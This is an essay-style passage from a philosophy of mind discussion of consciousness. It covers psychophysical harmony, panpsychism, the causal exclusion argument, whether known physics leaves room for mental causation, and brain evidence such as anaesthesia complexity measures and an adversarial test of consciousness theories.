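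The collapse problem is a weaker objection to psychophysical laws than to the definition of emergence. Nobody could deduce pain from the properties that physics describes without adding a hidden disposition to produce it, and that disposition is as unexplained as the law it replaces. The collapse problem may even help defenders of such laws answer Strawson, who allows the smallest things to have brute basic properties. Woodward's collective power, which particles exercise together to produce consciousness, is a property of this kind. Strawson could object that such a power only restates the fact it is meant to explain, but the same is true of the tendency of masses to attract one another.

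### Why experiences fit behaviour

If psychophysical laws could have been different, it seems lucky that they are as they are. James asked epiphenomenalists why harmful things feel bad. Cutter and Crummett generalize this puzzle, and call the fit between experiences and the rest of our lives psychophysical harmony.

They begin by assuming that experience is not physical and that every physical event in the brain has a sufficient physical cause. Their first example, like James's, is pain, which is bad and gives people a reason to avoid whatever causes it. The laws that link brain states to experiences might have linked the brain state that causes avoidance to pleasure instead. Evolution can explain why animals have that brain state but not why it hurts, because natural selection does not act on the laws.

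A second kind of harmony is between experiences and what people say about them. A common cause, such as a brain state that produces both the experience and the report, does not fully explain this harmony. Cutter and Crummett imagine two machines that print words and make sounds. One always makes a crunching sound when it prints "HIGH", and a common cause inside the machine would explain that. The other makes a high sound when it prints "HIGH" and a loud one when it prints "LOUD". A common cause explains why each word always goes with the same sound, but not why the words are true of the sounds.

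Some of the agreement between what people say and what they experience is easy to explain. If red things looked to some people as green things look to us, their word "red" would refer to that experience, and they would still use it correctly. But people also say that seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green. If the laws gave them the same buzzing noise whatever they looked at, this would be false no matter what their color words referred to.

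Cutter and Crummett conclude that harmony is evidence for God, who would have a reason to choose laws that let people act sensibly and know their own minds. Their argument uses Bayes's rule, which says how evidence should change the odds of a hypothesis:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks atheism is ten times as likely as theism, so the odds of theism are 1 to 10. If harmony is fifty times as likely with God as without, the new odds are 50 to 10, and theism is five times as likely as atheism. They think fifty is a very conservative figure.

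The figure depends on the alternatives. If there were twenty separate laws for twenty kinds of feeling, and each had an even chance of fitting behaviour, the chance of all of them fitting would be about one in a million. But if one general law covered every feeling and only its direction were open, so that alarm went with either pain or pleasure, the chance would be one half. Harmony could then be at most twice as likely with God, and odds of 1 to 10 that God exists would rise to no better than 1 to 5. The real case is probably somewhere in between, since a law could go wrong in more ways than by reversing pain and pleasure. Nobody knows how to assign probabilities to laws of nature in general, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

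Naturalists can also deny that there is any luck to explain. If pain is by definition whatever state makes people avoid damage, as Lewis thought, then pain and avoidance automatically go together. Mørch points out that identity theorists still have to explain why the state that causes avoidance is pain. They can reply that an identity couldn't have been otherwise, but it still looks surprising to someone who doesn't know which identities hold. Mørch's own proposal is that pain makes animals avoid things because of how it feels, which removes the coincidence without appealing to God.

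Another possible answer is that pain is bad only because people dislike it and try to avoid it. Any experience linked to avoidance would then be bad, so the match would be guaranteed. Cutter and Crummett reply that a mind with no body that felt exactly what a torture victim feels would also be in a terrible state, although it couldn't avoid anything. This reply is convincing if such a mind is possible, but a physicalist will probably say that it isn't.

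Pautz finds the harmony deeply troubling but rejects the theistic explanation. He asks why we shouldn't believe in a God who loves cheese, given how much cheese there is. Cutter and Crummett answer that there are countless equally arbitrary gods, so each is extremely improbable to begin with, whereas a perfectly good and powerful God is a simple hypothesis. That reply is fair, but suffering is a bigger problem for them. Pain is useful when it makes someone drop a hot plate, but a dying patient may be in agony for weeks when nothing can be done. The laws that produce the harmony also produce this agony, and a good God would have had a reason to choose gentler ones.

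Physical laws may also depend on luck to have any effect. In *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, Cutter and Saad point out that the universe might have started in a state to which its laws did not apply. A law of gravity, for example, would have no effect in a world without mass. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid similarly asks why the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe so that there is any experience at all. Both kinds of law need this match, but psychophysical laws also seem to give creatures feelings that suit them.

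### Panpsychism

Strawson avoids brute emergence by concluding that the smallest things already involve experience. He follows the physicist Arthur Eddington, who said that in physics we know atoms only through readings on instruments. From these readings we learn how matter behaves but not what it is like in itself. Our own brain is the only piece of matter we know from the inside, and there we find experience. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to assume that the inner nature of matter is incompatible with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. Chalmers's zombie argument leaves open the possibility that the inner nature of matter involves experience.

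Bruentrup, in *Emergent Panpsychism*, bases the view on the principle that nothing can give what it does not have. A world of only abstract objects, such as numbers, could never produce a stone, however the numbers were arranged. The principle can't apply to every property, since molecules that are not liquid make up a liquid. It is plausible only for differences as great as the one between numbers and stones. People who think experience can't be deduced from physics may well agree that experience and matter differ that much.

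However, panpsychists have to explain how tiny experiences could add up to a person's experience, which is known as the combination problem. William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. Even if the men stand close together and each thinks hard of his word, nobody is aware of the whole sentence. Similarly, if each of the roughly 10²⁶ atoms in a brain had a faint experience, it would still be unclear why there was also someone with a headache. According to the philosopher Philip Goff, this emergence of large experiences from tiny ones is arguably just as unintelligible as the emergence that Strawson rejects.

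Bruentrup distinguishes two kinds of panpsychism. On the constitutive view, a person's experience consists of small experiences, as a wall consists of bricks. This view needs no further law, but it faces the combination problem directly. On the non-constitutive view, the small experiences produce a unified experience that is more than their sum. Bruentrup thinks this view has advantages, for example in explaining how people can act. But it is a form of strong emergence, and presumably needs a basic law about which small experiences produce a large one.

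That law would at least connect experiences with other experiences, rather than matter with feeling. But panpsychists have to believe in an enormous number of experiences that nobody has detected. Someone whose only worry was bruteness has little reason to adopt panpsychism, since the particles' experiences are themselves unexplained. It makes more sense for someone who can accept brute facts at the most basic level of nature but not higher up.

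### An explanation nobody can grasp

Colin McGinn offers a way to avoid a brute fact without giving particles experiences. In his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, he argued that some natural property of the brain makes its link with consciousness perfectly intelligible, but that human minds can't understand this property. Similarly, a monkey can't form the idea of an electron, even though electrons aren't supernatural.

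McGinn's reason is that people have only two ways of approaching the link. They can look inward, which teaches them about experiences but not about the brain, or they can use their senses, which teach them only about those features of the brain that things in space can have. Scientists infer things they can't perceive, such as atoms, to explain things they can perceive, but McGinn thinks that no explanation of what we can perceive in the brain would ever need to mention consciousness.

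This would satisfy Strawson's requirement, because the link would be intelligible to God. If Broad's archangel had no human limits, he could deduce the smell of ammonia after all, and the smell would be weakly emergent. The history of chemistry is also somewhat encouraging for McGinn, because the differences between the elements seemed fundamental until physicists found the structure that explains them.

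McGinn thinks that a hidden property must exist because the brain's production of consciousness would otherwise be a miracle. His argument is weak here because it assumes that a basic psychophysical law can't be the answer, which Chalmers denies. McGinn's account of our limits is also open to question, because scientists don't have to choose between introspection and studying the brain. They can ask people what they feel while recording their brain activity, and a theory that explained both might use ideas that neither source would suggest alone. If McGinn is right, no such theory would ever make the link between brain and consciousness intelligible. But the correlations could still be exactly those that Chalmers expects, so they couldn't show whether a hidden explanation or a brute law lies behind them.

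## Does physics leave room for consciousness to act?

Suppose that pain is not physical and that it makes Ann pull her hand away from a pin. Some particles in her nerves must then move differently than they would have if she had felt nothing. So a psychophysical law that gives pain this influence has consequences for how matter moves, and physicists already know a great deal about that. Many of them think that known physics leaves no room for nonphysical pain to have such an effect.

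### The exclusion argument

Buckareff and Hawkins, in *Emergent Mental Properties are Not Just Double-Preventers*, trace the philosophical form of this objection to Norman Malcolm, who in 1968 compared explanations of people's movements by purposes with explanations by mechanisms. Jaegwon Kim turned Malcolm's question about explanations into one about causes. The philosopher Sophie Gibb sets out the resulting problem as four claims that each seem plausible:

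1. Relevance: mental events make a difference to physical events.
2. Closure: all the causes of a physical event are physical, and so are the causes of those causes, and so on.
3. Exclusion: as a rule, an event does not have two separate sufficient causes.
4. Distinctness: mental events are not physical events.

When a pin pricks Ann and she pulls her hand away, Closure implies that physical events were enough to move the hand. If Relevance and Distinctness are true, her pain also made a difference and was not one of those events. The movement then seems to have two causes, each enough without the other, as when two members of a firing squad hit a man's heart at the same moment. Exclusion implies that such cases are rare, and it would be strange if everything people did because of a feeling were one of them.

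Most theories of mind escape the problem by rejecting one of the claims.

| Claim rejected | Who rejects it | What happens when the pin pricks Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Epiphenomenalists | Her brain moves her hand, and the pain has no physical effect |
| Closure | Believers in souls or non-physical experiences that act on the body | Her pain helps to move her hand, and physical causes alone would not have been enough |
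| Exclusion | Most non-reductive physicalists | Her pain and her brain state both cause the movement, harmlessly |
| Distinctness | Identity theorists | Her pain is a brain event, so there is only one cause |

The non-reductive physicalists' answer depends on how tightly pain and brain are connected. Suppose a lamp lights whenever two cells are on in the ring of four. If the ring is in the arrangement 1100, the lamp lights because of the arrangement and also because two cells are on. These are not independent causes, like the two marksmen, because it is absolutely necessary that two cells are on in that arrangement. But if only a law of nature connects Ann's brain state with her pain, the brain state could have occurred without the pain and would have moved her hand anyway. People who believe in psychophysical laws therefore can't easily use this answer.

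Closure also comes in different strengths. The usual principle allows a non-physical cause alongside a sufficient physical one, so Kim needs Exclusion to rule out the non-physical cause. Gibb's version allows no non-physical causes, so a distinct pain could matter to Ann's movement only in some way other than causing it.

### Mattering without causing

Gibb thinks this is possible, and that a dualist can accept all four claims. Her model is double prevention, in which one thing stops another from preventing an effect. Buckareff and Hawkins illustrate it with someone who swallows a slow poison, receives an antidote, and then drinks water containing a chemical that neutralises the antidote. The chemical doesn't poison the victim, but the victim dies because it stopped the antidote from working.

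Their example for the mind is Fred, a man with a cat asleep on his lap. He is uncomfortable and wants to move, but he also wants the cat to stay. A brain event is about to make his muscles contract. His wish to keep the cat there would block the contraction, but his stronger wish to move prevents that. On Gibb's account, the brain event is the complete cause of the movement, so Closure is true. Fred would not have moved without the wish to move, so Relevance is true too.

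Kim Davies objects that this requires a suspicious harmony. Fred's wish to keep the cat there has the power to interfere with his muscles. If that power ever operated, a non-physical event would change a physical one, so Gibb needs it never to operate. Whenever Fred's brain is about to move him, a stronger wish must override any opposing one. Buckareff and Hawkins answer that, for Gibb, laws only describe what powers do, and the stronger power always prevails. This explains what happens when two wishes conflict, but not why the stronger wish always agrees with what the brain was going to do. A law that makes the same brain event produce both the movement and the stronger wish would explain the agreement, but then the explanation depends on the law, and its convenient form needs explaining, as in James's puzzle about pain.

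Buckareff and Hawkins take another of Davies's objections more seriously. Suppose Ann pricks her finger on a pin and has no wish to leave it there. Nothing threatens to stop her hand from moving, so her pain has nothing to prevent. They conclude that double prevention can't fully explain mental causation, and propose that mental properties also help to structure causal processes. If this structuring sends particles along different paths, it conflicts with Closure. If it doesn't, it is hard to say what the pain contributes.

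### Is closure a claim of physics?

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, argue that physics contains no closure principle because it contains no notion of cause. Newton's law f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without making force the cause and acceleration the effect. People supply the direction because they can change an object's acceleration by changing the force on it. They also know that warming a room moves a thermometer's needle, but pushing the needle does not warm the room. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) makes a similar suggestion.

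According to Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, physics requires only determinism, meaning that the physical state of the world at one time and the laws fix its state at the next. They argue that Kim wrongly equates determinism with Closure. They accept determinism but describe a system in which a higher level causes changes at a lower one through feedback, as in a thermostat. Turning the dial from 18 to 21 degrees makes the boiler come on because the thermostat compares the room's temperature with the target and acts to reduce the difference. The dial is therefore a cause, even though every atom in the boiler still obeys physics.

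This is a good defence of mental causes for people who think the mind is physical, but it doesn't help those who think it isn't, because the problem can be stated without the word "cause". If Ann's physical state and the physical laws fix where her hand will be in a second's time, a non-physical pain can't change where it will be. If they fix only the odds of where it will be, the pain can't change those odds.

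Physicalists usually defend closure, but they can also deny it. Physicalist emergentists hold that mental events are physical but act on their parts in ways that the physics of the parts does not imply. They argue that neither the evidence nor physicalism itself supports closure well. They have a point about physicalism, because if Ann's pain is a physical event, its influence on her neurons does not break the rule that physical events have physical causes. But it does break the narrower rule that particles move as particle physics predicts, so what the evidence supports matters more.

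### What field theory covers

Carroll makes the most detailed case for the narrower rule, using what he calls the Core Theory. This combines the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity for weak gravitational fields. It is an effective field theory, which means physicists expect it to be accurate only when interacting particles exchange less than a certain amount of energy. Experiments have confirmed it up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, and the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 10² electronvolts. For consciousness to make these reactions depart from known physics, the theory would have to fail at energies a billion times lower than those at which it has already succeeded.

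Older theories did not come with limits of this kind. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, points out that nobody could tell from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail. It might have failed for very weak forces, fast objects or antimatter, but it turned out to fail where gravity is strong. With an effective field theory, physicists know in advance that energy determines where it fails, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold. Locality means that a field at one point responds directly only to fields at that point, including how they vary there.

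Unknown particles or forces could still exist, but Carroll argues that they would affect ordinary matter too weakly to make a difference in a brain. He bases this on crossing symmetry, a property of field theories. If a new particle could push electrons around, physicists could use the same interaction to create it by colliding electrons with their antiparticles. Such experiments would already have produced any particle that was light enough and interacted strongly enough to affect a nerve cell.

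Known particles can't easily have hidden mental states either. Suppose every electron could be "happy" or "sad" as well as spin up or spin down. Collisions would then have more possible outcomes, which would change their measured rates. Atoms would also change. No two electrons in an atom can be in the same state, so only two fit into the innermost shell, one for each spin. With happy and sad versions, four would fit, and lithium would not be a reactive metal. These problems would disappear if all electrons were always happy, but then their happiness would never make a difference.

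Carroll argues that if the theory is local, the size of a brain does not matter, even though a brain contains about 10²⁷ particles and colliders usually test a few at a time. An electron responds to the fields where it is, whether it is in a rock or a brain. A brain is also nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. Carroll divides its volume into cubes whose sides are the Compton wavelength of the electron, a natural unit of length of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres. A brain of 1,260 cubic centimetres contains about 10³² of these cubes, so there is less than one particle for every hundred thousand cubes. Such a low density gives physicists no reason to expect new behaviour.

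Carroll doesn't present this argument as a proof. He shows what follows if brains obey an effective field theory, and someone who believes that pain moves particles will deny that brains obey one. Nobody has tracked the particles in a living brain to check. The argument is still strong because such a person must reject locality, or another principle behind the theory, without any evidence from physics for doing so.

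The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder claims more broadly in Backreaction's *What is emergence?* (2020) that strong emergence of any kind would require some objects to behave in ways that conflict with the Standard Model. When a reader objected that nobody can derive high-temperature superconductivity from that model, she replied that it doesn't matter whether people can do the derivation. If the model is right about the particles, it implies whatever the superconductor does. That is correct about behaviour, but on Chalmers's definition an epiphenomenal pain would also be strongly emergent, and it would not make any particle depart from the Standard Model.

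Simpson (2024), in *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics*, argues that mind can be a basic part of nature without changing any physical law. On his view the universe as a whole has a mind, and the laws of physics express its power to direct its particles. He thinks Carroll must choose between a God who imposes the laws, laws that human minds construct, and a universe with a mind. Even if he is right, the universe's mind is not Ann's, and explaining why electrons obey their laws everywhere doesn't explain how Ann's pain makes a difference to her hand.

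### A law that switches on only in brains

Carroll and Parola set out what someone who rejects these assumptions could say instead. In simplified notation, their rule for a particle is:

new state of particle i = S(aᵢ) + I(aᵢ, neighbours) + σ(a) × N(aᵢ, other particles, b)

Here aᵢ is the particle's present state and a is the state of all the particles together. S is what the particle would do by itself, and I is the effect of the particles that interact with it directly. Ordinary physics has only these two terms. The remaining term contains a switch, σ, which is zero in small systems and nonzero only in certain large arrangements. The variable b belongs to the whole system, and the particles do not determine its value. Carroll and Parola call this augmented emergence, their version of strong emergence.

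A toy example with invented numbers shows how such a term could go unnoticed. Suppose particles sit in a ring, each with a number. At each step, a particle's new number is the average of its own old number and its left neighbour's. The switch turns on only if the ring has at least six particles with alternating low and high numbers. When it is on, each step also adds b/10 to every particle's number, where b is the strength of a feeling.

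| Ring | Strength of feeling, b | Ordinary rule predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 8 | none | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| 4, 8, 4, 8, 4, 8 | 0 | all 6 | all 6 |
| 4, 8, 4, 8, 4, 8 | 5 | all 6 | all 6.5 |

Physicists could test a billion pairs without finding the extra term, because the ordinary rule is correct for pairs. They would be wrong to apply that rule to the larger ring, and studying the particles more closely wouldn't correct the mistake. The last two rows start with the same numbers and end with different ones, so the particles' states don't determine what happens next.

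The case would be different if every particle in the larger ring always gained 0.5, whatever anyone felt. The ordinary rule would still be incomplete, but the numbers alone would determine the result. Carroll and Parola count this as weak emergence, and call the apparent influence of the whole on its parts "counterfeit" downward causation. Carruth (2018), in *Emergence, Reduction and the Identity and Individuation of Powers*, explains why the two sides might disagree about such a case. Philosophers who think that one power can show itself in many ways, depending on what else is present, could say that the particles always had the power to gain 0.5 when the right other particles were present, and that the ring has no power of its own. That view is harder to defend when b varies independently of the particles.

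Carroll and Parola don't believe that any such term exists for particles. Anyone proposing one would have to show that the equations have definite solutions and don't produce runaway growth. In the toy case, such growth might occur if larger numbers strengthened the feeling and a stronger feeling raised the numbers. The term would also have to preserve the symmetry behind the conservation of electric charge, and either obey the other conservation laws or violate them by too little for experiments to detect.

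The switch is the strangest part, because each particle's behaviour depends on an arrangement that extends far beyond it. Bacteria can respond to their wider surroundings, for example by turning on certain genes when enough other bacteria are nearby. But they have internal machinery that detects crowding, while an electron has no parts that could do this. Carroll therefore thinks that wholes might influence their parts in interesting ways when the parts are cells or people, but finds this much less plausible for particles. Even if pain acted on whole neurons, the particles that make up those neurons would still have to move differently.

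### Conservation of energy

The numbers in the larger ring add up to 36 at the start, and under the ordinary rule that total stays the same after a step. With a feeling of strength 5, it rises to 39. If the numbers stood for energy, the feeling would have created three units of it. Critics of Descartes already objected in the seventeenth century that a soul could not move a body without breaking a conservation law.

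A dualist can avoid this result in two ways. The feeling might have energy of its own, which falls from 5 to 2 as the particles gain 3, so the total stays at 41. Or the feeling might only redistribute energy, adding 0.5 to half the particles and taking 0.5 from each of the others. Carroll raises the first possibility when he asks whether energy might pass between matter and a "mental sector". He treats this as a question a theory would have to answer, not as a refutation.

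The philosopher of physics J. Brian Pitts argues that the usual objection, which says a soul can't act on the brain because energy is conserved, assumes what it is supposed to prove, that no soul acts on the brain. Emmy Noether showed in 1918 that conservation of energy is connected with the laws being the same at all times, and conservation of momentum with their being the same in all places. If a soul acts on a brain at particular times and places, the laws for matter alone are different there, so we should expect the energy of matter to change where the soul acts and stay constant everywhere else.

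Measurements of energy are also unlikely to settle the matter. A resting person gives off about 100 watts. If a soul opened a billion channels in nerve cells every second, using ten times the typical energy of random heat motion at body temperature to open each one, it would add about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. No measurement of body heat could detect so small a difference.

Pitts also finds a more serious difficulty in general relativity. Einstein's equations require the energy and momentum of matter to balance at every point. In the simplest case, Pitts argues, a soul's influence on matter would have to be the same everywhere and at all times, so in practice there would be none. He thinks more complicated theories might reduce the problem. Electric charge raises a similar problem. Carroll considers the possibility that mental states change the masses or charges of particles in the brain. But Maxwell's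 equations have no solution if charge appears from nowhere, so a law under which pain changed an electron's charge would also need new equations for electricity. Conservation doesn't refute souls by itself, but it makes any theory that includes them much more complicated.

### Acting through quantum chance

Quantum mechanics seems to offer an easier way for experience to act, because it gives only the odds of many events. A measurement has several possible outcomes, and the theory assigns each outcome a number called its amplitude. According to the Born rule, the probability of outcome a is p(a) = |ψₐ|², where ψₐ is the amplitude. Carroll writes down what someone would have to put in its place:

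p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

Mₐ stands for something mental about the situation, and f is a new rule for combining it with the amplitude. In a laboratory without conscious equipment, f could give the same odds as the Born rule. In a brain, it might make some chemical reactions more likely than others. Carroll calls this "a wild modification of conventional physics", not a loophole in it. A serious theory would have to explain what Mₐ is and how it changes over time, and specify f in full.

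Such a theory would be testable in principle. Suppose the Born rule gives a molecule in a nerve ending a probability of 0.5 of changing shape, and pain raises this to 0.51. In N trials, the observed share typically differs from the true probability by about 0.5/√N. An experimenter would need about 62,500 trials to reduce this error to one-fifth of the 0.01 shift.

The theory would also have to deal with entanglement. Suppose Ann and Ben each measure one of two entangled particles whose spins always turn out opposite. Under the Born rule, each result is equally likely. If Ann could make "up" come out 60 per cent of the time, Ben's particle would come out "down" 60 per cent of the time, however far away he was. By choosing whether to use her influence, she could send him a message faster than light. Someone who proposes f must either accept faster-than-light messages or explain why minds can't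 influence entangled particles this way.

Chalmers and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen have studied a different proposal, which goes back to the physicist Eugene Wigner. In their version, consciousness causes the quantum jump, or collapse, that takes a system from a combination of several possible states, known as a superposition, into one of them. Consciousness doesn't change the odds of each outcome.

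The simplest form of the proposal, that conscious states can never be in a superposition, fails because it implies that nobody would ever wake up. A quantum system that starts in one state moves away from it slowly at first, so the probability of finding it in a new state after a short time t is about (t/T)², where T is a constant. If collapse happens n times during that period, the probability falls to about (t/T)²/n. Physicists call this the quantum Zeno effect. Suppose a sleeping brain would have a one per cent chance of having become conscious after a certain time. If consciousness forced a million collapses in that period, the chance would fall to one in a hundred million.

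Chalmers and McQueen therefore consider a version in which conscious states can be in superpositions, but only briefly. They use integrated information to measure how much the superposed states differ, and a bigger difference makes collapse happen sooner. This makes their idea more precise than most talk about mind and quantum mechanics. It also makes the idea testable, because two quantum computers that differed in integrated information should lose their superpositions at different rates.

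Even if the test succeeded, consciousness would not act in the way people usually suppose. Ann's pain might help to bring about a collapse, but the Born rule would still give the odds of each outcome, and the badness of the pain would not raise the odds that her hand pulled away. Carroll makes a related point about Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff's theory, in which collapse happens when certain physical conditions occur in the brain. The theory might explain some features of human thought, but it treats questions about how things feel in the same way as any other physical theory.

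### Would it be the experience that acts?

If physicists found an extra term that switched on only in brains, they would still have to show that the variable b was a feeling and not some unknown physical quantity. Carroll adds that if physical states fix mental states, and mental states affect behaviour, one can leave out the middle step and write a law that goes straight from physical states to behaviour. He treats this as equivalent to mental states having no effect. That goes too far, because the shorter law might differ from known physics, and the feeling might be the reason for the difference. But the shorter law would predict behaviour just as well, so predictions alone couldn't show that the feeling did anything.

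The philosopher Patrick Lewtas argues that experience could not itself act. His paper *The Impossibility of Emergent Conscious Causal Powers* (2017) presents emergentists with a dilemma in which a conscious property must bring about its effects either actively (roughly, through its own nature) or in some other way. If it does so actively, Lewtas argues, it can't have causal powers at all. One way to see the worry is that a pain's feel and its power to move a hand seem to be two things. If only a contingent link joins them, the feel isn't what moves the hand.

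Lewtas argues that if the property is not active, emergentists commit themselves to incompatible accounts of causation. He had already argued in *Panpsychism, Emergentism and the Metaphysics of Causation* (2016) that emergentism requires a weak account of causation, which cannot be combined with any strong account. On a weak account, roughly, causes and effects occur together in a regular pattern or under a law. On a strong account, a cause brings about its effect because of what it is. An emergentist who says that brains and experiences merely occur together by law, but that experiences really make matter move, seems to need both accounts.

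Lok-Chi Chan and Andrew Latham argue in *The Possibility of Emergent Conscious Causal Powers* (published online in 2021) that Lewtas relies on assumptions about emergence, experience and causation that have plausible alternatives. At least two seem available. One is to accept a weak account of causation for both physical and mental causes. This avoids any conflict, because Ann's pain then moves her hand in the same sense as one billiard ball moves another. Another is to keep a strong account but follow Mørch in denying that a pain's feel and its power are separate, which gives experience the kind of influence that most people think it has.

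So Lewtas has not shown that experience can't act. His dilemma is mainly a problem for the view that experience is a brute addition to the brain but still produces its effects by its nature.

### How likely are new laws?

Few physicists have estimated the probability that consciousness changes the laws of motion. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) gives a credence of 0.2 to there being new laws, connected with consciousness, for how physical states change over time. He gives 0.15 to such laws also making it possible to build an effective consciousness meter.

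Kent reaches the first figure by weighing positions that all seem to him to have serious problems. James's argument about why injuries hurt and the arguments for panpsychism and dualism all suggest there should be new laws. Epiphenomenalism and illusionism suggest there should not. Physics also describes living creatures very well, with no dramatic anomalies, so any new effect would have to be subtle. Kent admits he is still struggling to sketch a model in which experience acts and that explains why our experiences suit our needs so well. James's argument, which relies on this fit, is a large part of Kent's case for new laws. If no one can describe a law that would explain the fit, it gives less reason to expect one.

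Kent's figure is also open to Carroll's objection that we shouldn't draw sweeping conclusions about physics, which we understand best, from consciousness, which we understand least. Kent replies in effect that scientists have usually been too confident in their current theories. That is a fair reason not to put the chance at zero, but well-tested theories have very rarely failed inside the range where physicists had tested them. Newton's law of gravity, for example, still works for sending rockets to the Moon.

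Kent lists several tests that experimenters could try. They could look for anomalous results from quantum computers, test collapse theories that use a mathematical measure of consciousness, study quantum effects in living organisms, or have widely separated people directly observe the results of measurements on entangled particles. A negative result would change the odds only slightly. If a test had a 30 per cent chance of revealing new laws that existed, finding nothing would lower Kent's probability for new laws from 0.2 to 0.14/0.94, or about 0.15. A clear deviation that other laboratories could repeat would raise the probability far more, because known physics makes such a deviation extremely unlikely.

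## What evidence from brains can decide

The tests Kent lists look for matter moving in ways that known physics doesn't predict. Most experiments on consciousness only try to find out which brain states go with which experiences, and views that otherwise disagree widely predict the same results. A given brain process will hurt every time it occurs if pain is that process, if a psychophysical law links it to pain, or if it causes pain in a soul by law.

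Some dualists think the soul uses the brain as a pianist uses a piano. Breaking the piano stops the music but not the pianist's thoughts, so on this view disabling the brain might cut people off from the world without ending their experience. Anyone who thinks experience follows no law has no reason to expect a stable pattern between the brain and experience.

### Anaesthesia and the magnetic pulse

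Anaesthetics test the comparison with the pianist. According to *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, propofol and xenon make people unresponsive and unconscious, in a state that resembles non-REM sleep. Ketamine can make people just as unresponsive, but they may still have experiences, as dreamers do. If the soul needed the brain only for sensing and acting, propofol and xenon should work like ketamine.

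The main evidence that people feel nothing under propofol is that they report nothing afterwards, but they might have had experiences and forgotten them. Descartes, who believed that the soul is always thinking, said much the same about deep sleep. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced a measure that doesn't require the person to say anything, the perturbational complexity index. They reasoned that a conscious brain must be integrated, so that distant areas affect one another, and able to produce many different patterns of activity.

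To calculate the index, researchers hold a magnetic coil against the scalp and send a brief pulse into the cortex. Electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a computer estimates which parts of the cortex were active at each moment in the next 300 milliseconds. It stores the estimates in a table, with ones for activity and zeros for none. The researchers measure how far a computer can compress this table and adjust the result for the amount of activity. If the whole cortex rises and falls together, the table compresses well, as 0101010101 shortens to "01 five times". If the response never spreads beyond the spot under the coil, most of the table is zeros and also compresses well. Only a response that is widespread and varied gets a high score.

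Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured, who could all say whether they had been conscious. A cutoff of 0.31 perfectly separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones. Scores were above it when participants were awake, dreaming or under ketamine, and below it when they were in non-REM sleep or under propofol, xenon or midazolam.

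The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit these participants. A better test is whether the same cutoff works for other people. Casarotto and colleagues applied it to patients with severe brain injuries, and it identified 94.7 per cent of those in a minimally conscious state, who show occasional signs of purposeful behaviour. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) repeated the procedure with 24 patients in Moscow, and the people who analysed the recordings didn't know the diagnoses. Eleven of the 12 minimally conscious patients scored above the cutoff.

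Results from patients who show only reflexes are harder to interpret. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes early studies in which such patients gave only simple, local responses to the pulse. But 9 of Casarotto's 43 unresponsive patients had high scores, as did 4 of the 11 that Sinitsyn and colleagues tested in Moscow. These people may be conscious and unable to show it, or the index may be wrong. After six months, one of the four Moscow patients had become minimally conscious, two had not improved, and the fourth's outcome was unknown.

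The index does not entirely rule out Descartes's view. Researchers calibrated it against people's reports, so if everyone under propofol had experiences and forgot them, a low score would indicate lost memory, not lost consciousness. This could be true of midazolam, which is well known for preventing people from forming memories. But it would have to be true of every condition below the cutoff, even though people who are dreaming or under ketamine, and are equally cut off from the world, remember at least some of what they felt. Hasker's view, that the soul depends on the brain for experience itself, fits these results without assuming forgotten experiences.

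### Producing particular experiences

The index measures only whether someone is conscious, but electrical stimulation gives evidence about what they feel. Before some operations for epilepsy, surgeons pass a small current through parts of the cortex while the patient is awake. Patients may see light or hear sounds, depending on where the current is applied. The surgeon decides when and where to apply it, so the experience can't have caused the brain activity.

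Pain is an exception, because stimulating the cortex almost never causes it. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports that two neuroscientists take this as a sign that the basic form of consciousness belongs to the brainstem. But one reason that stimulation rarely hurts may be that surgeons seldom reach the right place. In 2012, Laure Mazzola and colleagues reported that only 1.4 per cent of 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients caused pain, and that most of the painful places were close together in a region deep inside the cortex. Whether pain arises in the brainstem or in this deep region, the answer would be compatible with identity theory, psychophysical laws and Hasker's view.

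### A test designed by rivals

Global workspace theory and integrated information theory can both accommodate the findings about anaesthesia, since a disabled cortex would presumably broadcast and integrate little information. To find out which theory is better, their defenders worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. The two sides agreed in advance on the experiment, the predictions and what would count as failure. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Their co-authors include Dehaene, Tononi, Koch and Chalmers.

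The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like symbols, one at a time, for half a second, one second or a second and a half. They pressed a button when they saw certain rare targets. All the pictures were easy to see, so neither side could blame a failed prediction on faint experiences. The neutral researchers scanned 120 participants with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The remaining 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons.

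| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too | The kind of picture in both places; the direction a face was turned reliably only at the back |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture does | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at a few places at the back; in the prefrontal cortex, a burst only at the start |
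| Which areas synchronise their activity? | Areas within the back of the cortex, for as long as the experience lasts | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; a brief prefrontal link, but not on the measure chosen in advance |

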